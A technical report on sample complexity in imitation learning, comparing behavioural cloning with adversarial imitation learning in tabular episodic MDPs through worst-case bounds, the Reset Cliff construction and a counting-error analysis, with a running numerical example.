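# Does adversarial imitation learning generalise better than behavioural cloning? Sample complexity in tabular episodic MDPs

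## The question, the two methods and the rules of comparison

In imitation learning, a program learns to act from recordings of an expert, without seeing the rewards that make some actions better than others. Each recording, or trajectory, lists the states the expert passed through and the action the expert took in each. The two main families of methods are behavioural cloning (BC) and adversarial imitation learning (AIL). BC treats the recordings as labelled data and learns to predict the expert's action from the state. AIL trains the learner to visit the same states, and take the same actions in them, as often as the expert does. It usually does this through a game between the learner and a classifier or reward function that distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the expert's.

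*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) tested GAIL, the best-known AIL method, on simulated robots. On the walking and running tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even from the smallest sets of demonstrations, and BC usually did much worse. The theoretical guarantees known at the time, however, favoured BC. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proved that in a finite problem with |S| states and H steps, BC comes within ε of the expert's total reward after roughly |S|H²/ε demonstrations. For two older AIL methods, feature expectation matching (FEM, 2004) and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL, 2007), the known guarantee was |S|H²/ε², which grows faster as ε shrinks. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Adversarial Imitation Learning with Known and Unknown Transitions* (Xu,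 Li and Yu, 2021) compared these guarantees and concluded that AIL was inferior in the worst case.

A later version of the same work, with Zhi-Quan Luo as a fourth author, restated the conflict as a question: does AIL "provably generalize better than BC"? The paper's title and content changed over three preprint versions between June 2021 and February 2022, the last of which was titled *On Generalization of Adversarial Imitation Learning and Beyond*. It was later split into two papers. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies the case of very few demonstrations. *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), 2023) covers the case where the learner must discover the environment's dynamics.

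The question remained open after those papers. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) write in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the benefits of letting an imitator practise in its environment "remain poorly understood".

Here, "generalise" means acting well in states that the demonstrations missed. In most of machine learning, a program generalises because new inputs resemble old ones, but the states in a table are only labels, so the expert's action in state 7 gives no information about what to do in state 8. Only the dynamics, the rule for where each action leads, connect the states. The question is therefore whether a method can use the dynamics to work out what to do in a state where it has no recorded action, and whether doing so makes it perform worse elsewhere.

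### The decision problem

The setting is the tabular episodic Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a horizon H (the number of steps in an episode), a distribution ρ over starting states, transition probabilities P_h(s′|s,a) and rewards r_h(s,a) between 0 and 1. The environment draws the first state from ρ. At each step h, the agent sees its state s_h, picks an action a_h and receives the reward r_h(s_h,a_h). The environment then draws the next state from P_h(·|s_h,a_h).

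A policy π gives the probability π_h(a|s) of taking action a in state s at step h. These policies are time-dependent, so the expert may act differently in the same state at steps 3 and 40, and the learner can learn nothing about the second action from seeing the first. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) bounds the distance between the cloned policy's trajectories and the expert's. The bound does not involve H for deterministic policies that are the same at every step, but for time-dependent policies the number of demonstrations needed grows with H. Policies below are time-dependent unless stated otherwise.

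The running example has 20 states, two actions and 100 steps. These sizes match the shortest version of a test problem that Xu and colleagues ran at horizons from 100 to 2,000 in their 2022 paper. A policy for this problem is a table with 20 × 100 = 2,000 cells, one for each state at each step. A single demonstration fills 100 of them, or 5%. The learner does not need the whole table, since the expert may never reach some cells, but identifying those cells in advance requires knowing the dynamics and the expert's policy.

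The second object, alongside the policy, is the state-action distribution d_h^π(s,a): the probability that an agent following π is in state s at step h and takes action a there. It builds up one step at a time. At the first step,

d_1^π(s,a) = ρ(s) · π_1(a|s),

and at every later step,

d_(h+1)^π(s′,a′) = [ Σ_(s,a) d_h^π(s,a) · P_h(s′|s,a) ] · π_(h+1)(a′|s′).

The bracket is the probability of arriving in s′, summed over all the ways of getting there, and the last factor is the probability of the action chosen there. In the running example, this gives 40 probabilities per step and 4,000 in all.

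The value of a policy, V(π), is the total reward it earns on average over an episode. Because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, the value takes a simple form:

V(π) = Σ_h Σ_(s,a) d_h^π(s,a) · r_h(s,a).

This formula depends on the policy only through its state-action distribution. A learner whose distribution equals the expert's therefore earns the same reward as the expert under every reward function, including the true one, which the learner never sees. This is the reason for matching distributions. However, the learner can only estimate the expert's distribution from a limited number of trajectories.

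### Counting demonstrations

The imitation gap measures how well the learner did:

gap = V(π^E) − E[V(π)],

where π^E is the expert's policy and the expectation runs over the random draw of the N demonstrations. With rewards between 0 and 1 the gap cannot exceed H, which is 100 in the running example. Nothing requires the expert to be optimal; the yardstick is the expert, not the best possible policy. Rajaraman and colleagues call the same quantity suboptimality, and the 2021 preprint calls it the policy value gap. The measure is still standard: *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses it too.

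Expert sample complexity turns this around and asks how many demonstrations bring the gap down to a chosen ε. To convert a bound on the gap into a sample complexity, set it equal to ε and solve for N. BC's bound is |S|H²/N, up to a constant, so

|S|H²/N = ε gives N = |S|H²/ε.

The generic bound for AIL is H√(|S|/N). Squaring both sides first,

H²|S|/N = ε² gives N = |S|H²/ε².

In the running example |S|H² is 200,000, and the two formulas give these orders of magnitude, with constants and logarithms left out:

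| Allowed gap ε, out of 100 | Demonstrations by BC's bound | Demonstrations by the generic AIL bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,000,000 | 20,000,000 |

Both columns equal |S|H² at ε = 1, whatever the number of states and the horizon. The early theory therefore made AIL look worse only when ε < 1, where the learner must lose less than one unit of reward over a whole episode, and gave AIL the smaller bound when ε > 1.

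Even so, the generic AIL bound could not explain the robot experiments. The gap can never exceed H, so a bound above H tells us nothing. BC's bound drops below H once N passes |S|H, or 2,000 demonstrations in the example, and the generic AIL bound does so once N passes |S|, or 20. At N = 1, neither bound is informative. Yet AIL had nearly matched the expert in experiments with one demonstration of a 1,000-step task. Xu and colleagues set out to explain this mismatch in 2022.

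A weak upper bound of this kind may reflect a weak proof rather than a bad method. A lower bound shows that the method can do that badly by giving an instance, meaning an MDP together with an expert policy, on which it does. The strongest lower bounds hold for every algorithm and lead to the minimax rate, which is the gap that the best algorithm can guarantee on its worst instance. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that this rate is |S|H²/N for a learner with only demonstrations. This matches BC's upper bound, so no other method can improve on BC's worst case in that setting by more than a constant factor.

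A lower bound for a single method is weaker evidence than a minimax lower bound, and the two are easy to confuse in a summary table. Li and colleagues therefore note in theirs that the lower bound they list from the 2022 paper applies to one AIL algorithm and is not minimax. BC and AIL may also have different worst-case instances, in which case ranking them by worst case doesn't determine which does better on a particular problem.

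The bounds also depend on how rewards are scaled. Li and colleagues cap the total reward of an episode at 1, whereas most of the tabular papers cap the reward of each step at 1. Converting from the per-step convention to the per-episode one means replacing ε by Hε. BC's |S|H²/ε then becomes |S|H/ε, and AIL's |S|H²/ε² becomes |S|/ε², which no longer depends on H. The learning problem is the same, since a gap of 1 out of 100 has become a gap of 0.01 out of 1, and both formulas still give 200,000 demonstrations in the running example. "Horizon-free" is therefore a strong claim only when each step's reward can be as high as 1, because it then means that the total loss stays constant as the maximum total reward grows. This report uses the term in that sense from here on.

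In some papers, ε measures a different quantity. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain a 1/ε rate for an AIL algorithm in both demonstrations and practice episodes, even when the expert is stochastic. But their ε bounds the gap in a game with penalty terms added to both the reward and the policy, not the plain imitation gap. They caution that their comparison with earlier methods must be read with these differences in objective and assumptions in mind.

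### The two methods as formulas

Write n_h(s,a) for the number of demonstrations in which the expert was in state s at step h and took action a, and n_h(s) for the number in which the expert was in s at step h at all. The tabular BC policy is

π_h^BC(a|s) = n_h(s,a) / n_h(s) if n_h(s) > 0, and 1/|A| otherwise.

The policy plays each action as often as the expert did in that cell, and chooses uniformly at random where there are no data. The formula follows from maximum likelihood, which selects the policy that makes the recorded data most probable. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum in which only the terms log π_h(a_h|s_h) depend on the policy. The dynamics therefore don't affect the maximisation, which splits into a separate estimation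 problem for each cell.

In cells with no data, every choice of action probabilities fits the data equally well, so choosing uniformly among the actions is a convention. Rajaraman and colleagues prove their bound for a deterministic expert and any deterministic policy that copies the recorded actions, whatever it does in cells with no data.

From here on, unless stated otherwise, the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. One visit to a cell is therefore enough for BC to learn the expert's action there, and all of BC's error comes from cells that no demonstration reached.

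AIL starts from the same counts but divides by a different number. It estimates the expert's state-action distribution as

d̂_h(s,a) = n_h(s,a) / N,

the share of all demonstrations that passed through that state and action at that step. An AIL method that uses these raw shares goes by the name of vanilla AIL. The version with the most complete theory, TV-AIL, picks the policy that minimises the sum of absolute differences, which is total variation distance up to a factor of two:

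min_π Σ_h Σ_(s,a) | d_h^π(s,a) − d̂_h(s,a) |.

The adversary comes from rewriting the absolute value. For any number x, |x| is the largest value of c·x with c between −1 and 1. Applying this to every term gives

min_π max_c Σ_h Σ_(s,a) c_h(s,a) · [ d_h^π(s,a) − d̂_h(s,a) ], with every c_h(s,a) between −1 and 1.

Here c is a penalty. The maximising player sets it to +1 wherever the learner goes more often than the expert did in the demonstrations, and to −1 wherever it goes less often. Once c is fixed, the part of the sum that comes from the demonstrations is constant, so by the value formula the learner's task is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward −c.

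GAIL has the same structure but uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence as its distance and a neural network as c, which classifies state-action pairs as the learner's or the expert's. FEM and GTAL use other norms. Xu and colleagues argue that the choice of distance should matter little, and in their experiments the alternatives performed comparably to TV-AIL on the test problem, but their theorems are about TV-AIL. The theorems also assume an exact minimiser, which a linear program can find in polynomial time in the tabular case. The comparison with BC therefore concerns how much data each method needs and leaves out the difficulty of training a neural network against an opponent that keeps changing.

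The two methods differ most in what they match. A state-action distribution factors as

d_h(s,a) = d_h(s) · π_h(a|s),

where d_h(s) is the probability of being in s at step h. BC matches the second factor, a conditional distribution: given the state, which action? AIL matches the product, a marginal distribution: how often this state and this action together? With unlimited demonstrations the distinction disappears, and both methods recover the expert's policy wherever the expert goes. With few, each has a weakness that the other lacks.

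Suppose episodes start in one of two states with equal probability, and seven of ten demonstrations start in the first and three in the second. BC estimates the probability of the expert's action as 7/7 in the first state and 3/3 in the second, so it copies the right action in both. AIL tries to match the observed visit frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3, although the true frequencies are 0.5 and 0.5. No policy can produce 0.7 and 0.3, because the learner does not choose where it starts. Chance variation in how often the expert visited a state therefore affects AIL's objective but not BC's.

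Suppose instead that no demonstration started in the second state. BC's estimate there is 0/0, so its choice of action is arbitrary. AIL has no data for that state at step 1 either, but it also uses the counts for step 2, and the learner's distribution at step 2 depends on its step-1 actions in both starting states. If one action in the unrecorded state leads to states the expert visits and the other leads away from them, the step-2 counts can favour the first action. BC's objective doesn't link steps in this way, and whether the link helps AIL depends on the dynamics.

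### What the learner may know

To evaluate AIL's objective, the learner needs d_h^π for policies other than the expert's, which demonstrations alone do not provide. Any comparison must therefore state what access each learner has.

In the offline setting, the learner gets only N trajectories, which is all BC needs. In the known-transition setting, the learner also knows ρ and every P_h exactly, but not the rewards or the expert's policy. Rajaraman and colleagues are thinking of robotics, where an engineer may have an accurate simulator but find it hard to write down what the expert is trying to achieve. Most of the theory of TV-AIL assumes this setting.

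GAIL works under a third arrangement. The dynamics are unknown, but the learner can play its own episodes and see where its actions lead, without seeing rewards. The number of episodes it must play is called the interaction complexity, which the UAI paper by Xu and colleagues counts separately from the number of demonstrations. This number can be large. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed few demonstrations, but about as much interaction with the environment as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had needed to train the expert from the true rewards.

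The fourth setting is the active one, in which the learner plays N episodes and may ask the expert what it would do in each state the learner reaches. The DAgger algorithm works this way. In the worst case this access does not help, because Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the lower bound of |S|H²/N still holds, though it may help on many problems.

Comparing offline BC with AIL under known transitions therefore gives AIL more information. This is hard to avoid, since tabular BC does not use the dynamics and AIL needs some access to them. It affects how to interpret a better result for AIL, because the offline lower bound covers every algorithm that uses only demonstrations. An AIL method that had to estimate the dynamics from those same demonstrations could not beat BC's worst-case rate.

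## How behavioural cloning fails: unseen states and compounding errors

The worst-case rate |S|H²/N comes from an upper bound for BC and a matching lower bound for every offline learner. Both proofs depend on the missing mass, the probability that the expert, at a given step, is in a state that no demonstration visited at that step.

### The missing mass

Take one state at one step, and let p be the probability that the expert is there. A single demonstration misses the state with probability 1 − p, and N independent demonstrations all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The state therefore adds p(1 − p)^N to the expected missing mass, and summing over states gives

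expected missing mass at step h = Σ_s p_s · (1 − p_s)^N.

A state that the expert visits often adds almost nothing to the chance of meeting an unseen state, because it has almost certainly appeared in the data. A state that the expert hardly ever visits also adds little, even when the data lack it. The contribution p(1 − p)^N is largest at p = 1/(N+1), which describes a state that the expert visits about once in N + 1 episodes.

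Rajaraman and colleagues show that even at this value the term is at most 4/(9N). The sum has |S| terms, so the expected missing mass at each step is at most 4|S|/(9N) for any dynamics and any expert. In the running example, with 20 states and 10,000 demonstrations, this bound is about 0.00089.

BC errs only in cells without data, so the probability that BC's action differs from the expert's in a state the expert reaches is at most the missing mass. If BC guesses uniformly between two actions in those cells, this probability is half the missing mass.

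### What one mistake can cost

In ordinary supervised learning, an error rate of 0.1% means that one prediction in a thousand is wrong, provided the training and test data come from the same distribution. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that imitation breaks this assumption, because the learner's actions influence which states it meets next. One wrong action can take BC into states that the expert never enters, where BC has no data and is therefore likely to go wrong again. This problem is usually called compounding errors.

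Ross and Bagnell's reduction bounds the imitation gap by δH². Here δ is the average of δ_h over the H steps, and δ_h is the probability that the learner's action at step h differs from the expert's, measured in the states that the expert visits.

One way to prove this, which Rajaraman and colleagues use, is to turn the learner into the expert one step at a time. Let hybrid k be the policy that follows the expert for the first k steps and the learner for the rest. Hybrid 0 is the learner and hybrid H is the expert, so the imitation gap is a sum of H small differences:

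V(π^E) − V(π) = Σ_h [ V(hybrid h) − V(hybrid h−1) ].

The two policies in each bracket differ only at step h. Both follow the expert up to that point, so they meet states with the expert's own frequencies, and both follow the learner afterwards. Their rewards can differ only if the learner's action at step h is wrong, which has probability δ_h, and only the H − h + 1 rewards from step h onwards are at stake. Therefore

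V(π^E) − V(π) ≤ Σ_h δ_h · (H − h + 1) ≤ H · Σ_h δ_h = δH².

One factor of H counts the opportunities to make a mistake, and the other counts the rewards that a mistake can cost. Replacing δ with the bound on the missing mass gives BC's guarantee:

expected gap ≤ 4|S|H²/(9N).

In the running example this is 8.9 out of 100, or 4.5 if the factor H − h + 1 stays in the sum. The guarantee is for the average over possible sets of demonstrations, but the bound is not much larger for an unlucky set. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the gap is at most of order |S|H²/N plus √|S|·H²·log(H/η)/N.

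The reduction is pessimistic because it assumes the policy may lose every reward after a mistake. Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which a policy that errs at rate δ does lose an amount of order δH², so the reduction cannot be improved in general. But the example does not show how high the error rate must be after N demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that BC needs only one trajectory to reach a gap of exactly zero on it, so the example does not limit how well BC can do with N demonstrations, let alone how well every possible algorithm can do. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) write in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that the literature before 2020 contained intuitive explanations of the H² but no proof that it was unavoidable. Such a proof needs a problem in which the demonstrations lack the necessary information.

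### Reset Cliff

Rajaraman and colleagues constructed such a problem, now known as Reset Cliff, in their 2020 paper. It has |S| − 1 good states and one bad state. Of the good states, |S| − 2 are rare, with a starting probability of 1/(N+1) each, and the last one has the remaining probability. In a good state, the expert's action gives a reward of 1 and redraws the state from the starting distribution. Any other action gives no reward and leads to the bad state, which has no rewards and no exit. The expert always stays in the good states, so its total reward is H.

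The rare states have exactly the probability that maximises p(1 − p)^N. All N demonstrations miss a given rare state at a given step with probability

(1 − 1/(N+1))^N ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

The running example has 18 rare states, each with probability about 0.0001. At any one step, six or seven of them are missing from the data, and the missing ones vary from step to step. The expected missing mass is 18 × 0.0001 × 0.37, or about 0.00066 per step.

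In the proof, the expert's action in each cell is independent and uniformly random, so the actions in other cells, including those for the same state at other steps, give no information about the action in a missing cell. A learner that knew the dynamics could check which action leads to the bad state. An offline learner cannot, because the data contain no visit to the missing cell and no wrong action anywhere else. Any rule for choosing an action there is therefore right with probability 1/|A|, which is at most one half.

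This argument gives the learner's average performance over randomly chosen experts. The learner does at least as badly on the worst expert as it does on average, so for every learner there is an expert, with its own version of Reset Cliff, on which the learner loses at least this much.

To add up the losses, Rajaraman and colleagues look at the first half of the episode. If the learner meets a missing state there and guesses wrongly, it loses at least about H/2. This gives

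gap ≥ (1 − 1/|A|) · (H/2) · [ 1 − (1 − (|S|−2)/(e(N+1)))^(H/2) ],

with H/2 in the exponent rounded down. The square bracket is a lower bound on the probability of meeting a missing state in the first half. When N is large, it is roughly proportional to |S|H/N, and the whole expression is of order |S|H²/N. When N is small, the bracket approaches 1 and the learner loses a constant fraction of H.

For the running example the formula guarantees a gap of at least 0.81. BC's exact gap is easy to calculate as well. BC guesses wrongly in half of the missing states, so at each step it falls into the bad state with probability 0.00033. It earns the reward at step h only if it has made no mistake up to and including that step, so

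gap = Σ_h [ 1 − (1 − 0.00033)^h ] ≈ 1.65.

Put differently, BC makes a fatal mistake in about 3.3% of episodes, and each one costs about 50 on average.

The formula |S|H²/N without its constants would give 20, which is 12 times as much. Most of the difference comes from three factors: only 37% of the rare states are missing at a given step, BC guesses correctly in half of those, and the average mistake comes halfway through the episode. The earlier table left out such constants, so its sample sizes are useful for comparing how the methods scale but overestimate how many demonstrations BC needs.

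We can check this account of BC's errors against an experiment by Xu and colleagues. They ran BC on a similar problem with 1,000 steps and 19 good states, all equally likely at the start. If the expert's action redraws the state uniformly, the expected missing mass after N demonstrations is (18/19)^N, and the same sum gives a gap of 998.9 after one demonstration and 997.6 after ten. Over 20 runs, they measured average gaps of 998.87 and 997.60. The gaps are this large because, with so few demonstrations, BC has no data for most cells and falls into the bad state within the first few steps.

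### What the lower bound rules out

Reset Cliff shows why AIL cannot beat BC in the worst case without a model of the environment or the chance to practise in it. An AIL method could try to estimate the dynamics from the demonstrations, but on Reset Cliff the demonstrations contain no example of what a wrong action does.

Even an offline learner that knows the expert is optimal faces the same bound, because the expert in Reset Cliff earns the highest possible reward at every step.

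### One worst case for each N

Each rare state in Reset Cliff has probability 1/(N+1), where N is the number of demonstrations, so the problem changes with N. With 1,000 demonstrations, the expert visits each rare state about once in a thousand episodes, and with 100,000, each is a hundred times rarer. The rate |S|H²/N describes this sequence of different problems.

On a fixed problem, the probabilities p_s stay the same as N grows, so each term p_s(1 − p_s)^N eventually shrinks exponentially. The table uses the same calculation as above to compare the two cases for the running example.

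| Demonstrations N | BC's gap on a Reset Cliff rebuilt for each N | BC's gap on the Reset Cliff built for N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 0.0002 |

In the middle column, ten times as many demonstrations reduce the gap by a factor of about ten. In the right-hand column, going from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations reduces it by a factor of about 8,000, because by then the expert has almost certainly visited every rare state at every step. On one small problem, BC's gap can therefore eventually fall much faster than 1/N without contradicting the lower bound.

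This distinction matters for the comparison with AIL because BC may need far fewer demonstrations than the minimax rate suggests if the expert visits every state it can reach fairly often. But the exponential fall begins only when N is well above 1/p for the rarest states that matter, and an engineer may not know how rare those states are.

### Asking the expert during practice

Querying the expert during practice, as DAgger does, doesn't help on Reset Cliff. If the learner departs from the expert's action, it lands in the bad state and learns nothing useful for the rest of the episode. It therefore learns most by following the expert's advice at every step, which produces an ordinary demonstration. After N such episodes, the learner has no more information than BC would get from N recorded demonstrations.

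Reset Cliff is an extreme case, because not even the expert could recover from a mistake there. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road can usually steer back. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues study problems in which recovery is possible in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021). They assume μ-recoverability, a condition that goes back to the paper that introduced DAgger. It means that, from any state at any step, taking one wrong action and then following the expert earns at most μ less reward than following the expert throughout. In Reset Cliff, a mistake at the first step loses the whole reward, so μ equals H. Where recovery is easy, μ might be 1 or 2, however long the episode.

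To see why this helps, we can reverse the order within each hybrid policy, so that it follows the learner first and the expert afterwards. Two neighbouring hybrids then differ in one action, after which both follow the expert. Under μ-recoverability, a mistake in that action lowers the expected return by at most μ instead of H − h + 1. Adding up the H differences gives a gap of at most μHε, where ε is the learner's average error rate. However, ε is now measured on the states that the learner visits, and recordings of the expert may not cover those, so the learner has to visit them and ask the expert what to do.

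The 2021 paper gives an algorithm that does so. It runs its current policy for one episode, queries the expert's action in every state visited, updates the policy and repeats this N times. The final policy is a random mixture of the N intermediate ones. This policy's expected error rate on the states it visits is of order |S|/N, so its gap is of order μ|S|H/N. Once N is at least |S|H, no learner with the same access can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The proof of that limit reuses Reset Cliff with every reward multiplied by μ/H, so that even a fatal mistake reduces the total reward by at most μ. With μ = 1 in the running example, μ|S|H/N is 0.2, compared with 20 for the offline rate, again leaving out constants.

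Offline learners don't get this improvement. The same paper adds one recovery action to the bad state of Reset Cliff, which makes the problem μ-recoverable for any μ ≥ 1. The expert would know which action it is but never visits the bad state, so the demonstrations don't reveal it. If there are at least H actions, a learner without access to the expert or the environment has a constant probability of failing to find it, and the gap is again of order |S|H²/N.

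The condition on the number of actions limits this result. With only two actions, as in the running example, a learner that guessed at random in the modified bad state would escape after two attempts on average. The theorem therefore proves a gap between offline and active learners when there are many actions, but does not establish how large the gap is when there are few.

*Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) states μ-recoverability in a form that also suits continuous actions, by letting the permitted loss from a mistake grow with its distance from the expert's action. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) considers a learner that can practise in the environment, query the expert, and use a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. Even with two-step episodes, no algorithm can guarantee success while keeping both practice steps and expert queries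 polynomial in H, 1/ε and the logarithm of the list's length. Access to the expert and the environment can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but only if the problem has further structure.

### Experts that act at random

If the expert randomises, one visit to a cell is no longer enough to learn the expert's policy there. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that BC's expected gap is then at most |S|H²·log(N)/N. This bound is worse than the deterministic one by only a factor of log(N), and it does not depend on the number of actions.

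The result is surprising because BC's estimates of the action probabilities converge slowly. Even with a single state, the total variation distance between the estimated and true action distributions shrinks only as √(|A|/N), so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell's reduction, which Rajaraman and colleagues extend to random experts, would turn this distance into a bound on the gap that shrinks more slowly and depends on |A|.

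The better bound comes from a different comparison between BC and the expert. In this comparison, the expert prepares a list of actions for every cell in advance, drawing each action independently from its policy. Whenever it reaches a cell while recording the demonstrations, it takes the next unused action on that cell's list. The data have the same distribution as before.

An imaginary policy that always plays the first action on each list behaves exactly like the expert when averaged over all possible lists, because an episode visits each cell at most once. It therefore earns the same expected reward. A learner can copy this policy in the cells that appear in the data, where the first action on the list is recorded, and must guess in the others. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that this learner has the same expected reward as BC, because the recorded actions in a cell are independent draws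 from the same distribution, so playing the first is equivalent on average to picking one at random.

The imaginary policy and the learner agree in every cell that the data cover. Their rewards can therefore differ only in episodes that reach a cell without data, and then by at most H. The number of actions does not affect the calculation, because BC's action probabilities need not be accurate. BC may play an action too often with one set of demonstrations and too rarely with another, but these errors cancel in the expected reward.

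The logarithm appears because the imaginary policy and the data come from the same lists and are not independent, so the probability of visiting a cell missing from the data is no longer the product p(1 − p)^N. Rajaraman and colleagues instead bound it by the smaller of p and (1 − p)^N, which is at most log(N)/N. Summing over the |S|H cells and multiplying by H gives the bound on the error. In the running example, this bound falls below the trivial value of 100 only after about 20,000 demonstrations. The deterministic lower bound still applies because a deterministic expert is a special case of a random one. BC is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible offline method.

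## How adversarial imitation fails: matching a noisy estimate

BC loses reward in states missing from the demonstrations, but AIL can lose reward even in states that appear there hundreds of times. This is because AIL tries to match visit frequencies estimated from N demonstrations, and every estimate has sampling error. The early theoretical case for AIL left this error out.

### The linear-horizon argument

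The argument goes back to *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019), and Xu, Li and Yu developed it further in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020). Both papers study infinite episodes in which a discount factor γ shrinks later rewards, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between BC's action probabilities and the expert's is ε on average over the expert's states, the gap is at most of order √ε/(1 − γ)², which is quadratic in the horizon. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence between GAIL's state-action distribution and the expert's is ε, the gap is at most of order √ε/(1 − γ), which is linear in the horizon.

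*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar contrast between two families of algorithms for episodes of fixed length. Algorithms in the first family play their own episodes and match the expert's average reward under every reward function in some class. If their average matching error per step is ε, they lose at most order εH. Methods that only compare actions in the expert's recorded states, such as BC, can lose order εH². For each family, the paper also gives an example where the loss is that large.

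The linear bound follows from the value formula. If the learner's state-action distribution is within total variation distance ε of the expert's at every step, the expected reward at each step differs by at most ε, and the total by at most εH. The bound has no second factor of H because the later distributions already reflect the effects of earlier mistakes.

For the same reason, the two ε's are not comparable. In a problem like CLIFF, an example from Swamy and colleagues, one wrong action traps the learner permanently. The expert gets a reward of 1 per step, and the trap gives 0. If a learner errs with probability p at the first step and never afterwards, its gap is pH. Its action error, averaged over the H steps, is p/H, so BC's bound gives (p/H) · H² = pH. Its distribution differs from the expert's by p at every step, because it is in the trap with probability p throughout, so AIL's bound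 gives p · H = pH.

With H = 100 and p = 0.01, the learner's ε is 0.0001 by BC's measure and 0.01 by AIL's, and both bounds give a loss of 1. AIL's linear bound is an advantage only if AIL can reach the same ε as BC, which on this problem would require a policy that errs 100 times less often. Swamy and colleagues warn that where the expert cannot recover from mistakes, keeping the matching error at a fixed ε may require an action error rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/H.

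The argument also doesn't tell us how many demonstrations are needed for a given ε. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) points out that the 2021 analysis assumes the learner can estimate the expert's averages arbitrarily well, so its bounds cover only the error from imperfect optimisation. A learner can match the recorded frequencies exactly and still differ from the expert, because the recorded frequencies differ from the expert's true ones. The abstract of the 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues nevertheless concludes that GAIL "thus has a better sample complexity", although the paper itself says that the linear bound does not make GAIL better overall.

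### From matching error to a number of demonstrations

Xu and colleagues trace the standard finite-sample analysis to the papers that introduced FEM and GTAL, and call it reduction and estimation. It first bounds the gap by the error in the estimated distribution, then bounds that error. Let π be the policy that TV-AIL picks, d^E the expert's true state-action distribution and d̂ the one counted from the demonstrations. For two distributions p and q, write

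‖p − q‖ = Σ_h Σ_(s,a) | p_h(s,a) − q_h(s,a) |.

The value formula gives the first line, because no reward is larger than 1:

V(π^E) − V(π) = Σ_h Σ_(s,a) [ d_h^E(s,a) − d_h^π(s,a) ] · r_h(s,a) ≤ ‖d^E − d^π‖.

The triangle inequality then routes the distance through the estimate:

‖d^E − d^π‖ ≤ ‖d^E − d̂‖ + ‖d̂ − d^π‖.

The last term is the quantity that TV-AIL minimises. The expert's own policy was among the candidates, at a distance of ‖d^E − d̂‖ from the target, so the policy that TV-AIL picked is at least as close. Therefore

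V(π^E) − V(π) ≤ 2 · ‖d^E − d̂‖.

If the optimiser stops early, at a policy whose distance exceeds the minimum by some amount, the bound grows by at most that amount.

The factor of 2 can be removed. At each step both distributions sum to 1, so the learner's total excess in some cells equals its total shortfall in others. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is largest when the reward is 1 wherever the learner falls short and 0 wherever it has an excess. The gap is then the total shortfall, which is half of ‖d^E − d^π‖, so the final bound becomes ‖d^E − d̂‖.

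It remains to bound the counting error. Fix a step and a state that the expert visits there with probability p. The number of visits among N independent demonstrations has a binomial distribution, so the estimated frequency has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N), which is at most √(p/N). The average absolute error is no larger than the standard deviation. Summing over the states gives

expected error at step h ≤ Σ_s √(p_s/N) ≤ √(|S|/N),

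where the last inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) is an equality when all states are equally likely. Adding up the H steps, and recalling that the gap can never exceed H, we get

expected gap ≤ min{ H, H√(|S|/N) }.

Swamy and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, and show that the gap is of order H/√N on some problems with only two states. Xu, Li and Yu (2021), in *More Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms with Known and Unknown Transitions*, the second version of their preprint, show that the total counting error is at most H√(2|S|·log(H/η)/N) with probability at least 1 − η over the random draw of demonstrations.

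Suppose that in the running example the expert visits all 20 states equally often at every step, and that N = 10,000. Each state then appears about 500 times at each step, give or take 22, so its estimated frequency is typically 0.05 ± 0.002. The data contain the expert's action hundreds of times in each of the 2,000 state-and-step cells, so BC's gap is effectively zero. AIL's target, however, is slightly wrong in every cell. These errors add up to about 3.5, and the derivation allows a gap of that size.

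AIL's bound shrinks more slowly than BC's because BC needs only one visit to a cell, while AIL matches estimated frequencies. These never become exact, and halving their error takes four times as many demonstrations.

A deterministic expert helps AIL in a different way, by reducing the number of state-action cells that contribute counting error. The table has |S||A| cells per step, but a deterministic expert uses only one action in each state, so demonstrations can fall into at most |S| of them. The other cells are zero in both the true distribution and the estimate, so they add no error. If the expert randomises over all its actions, the same calculation gives √(|S||A|/N) per step. In the running example with 10,000 demonstrations, the bound rises from 4.5 to 6.3. BC's bound does not depend on |A|, even for random experts.

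The derivation does not use the dynamics. It treats the error at each step as a separate loss and adds the losses up, so the bound holds for every tabular problem but may be very loose on a particular one.

### What changes with another distance

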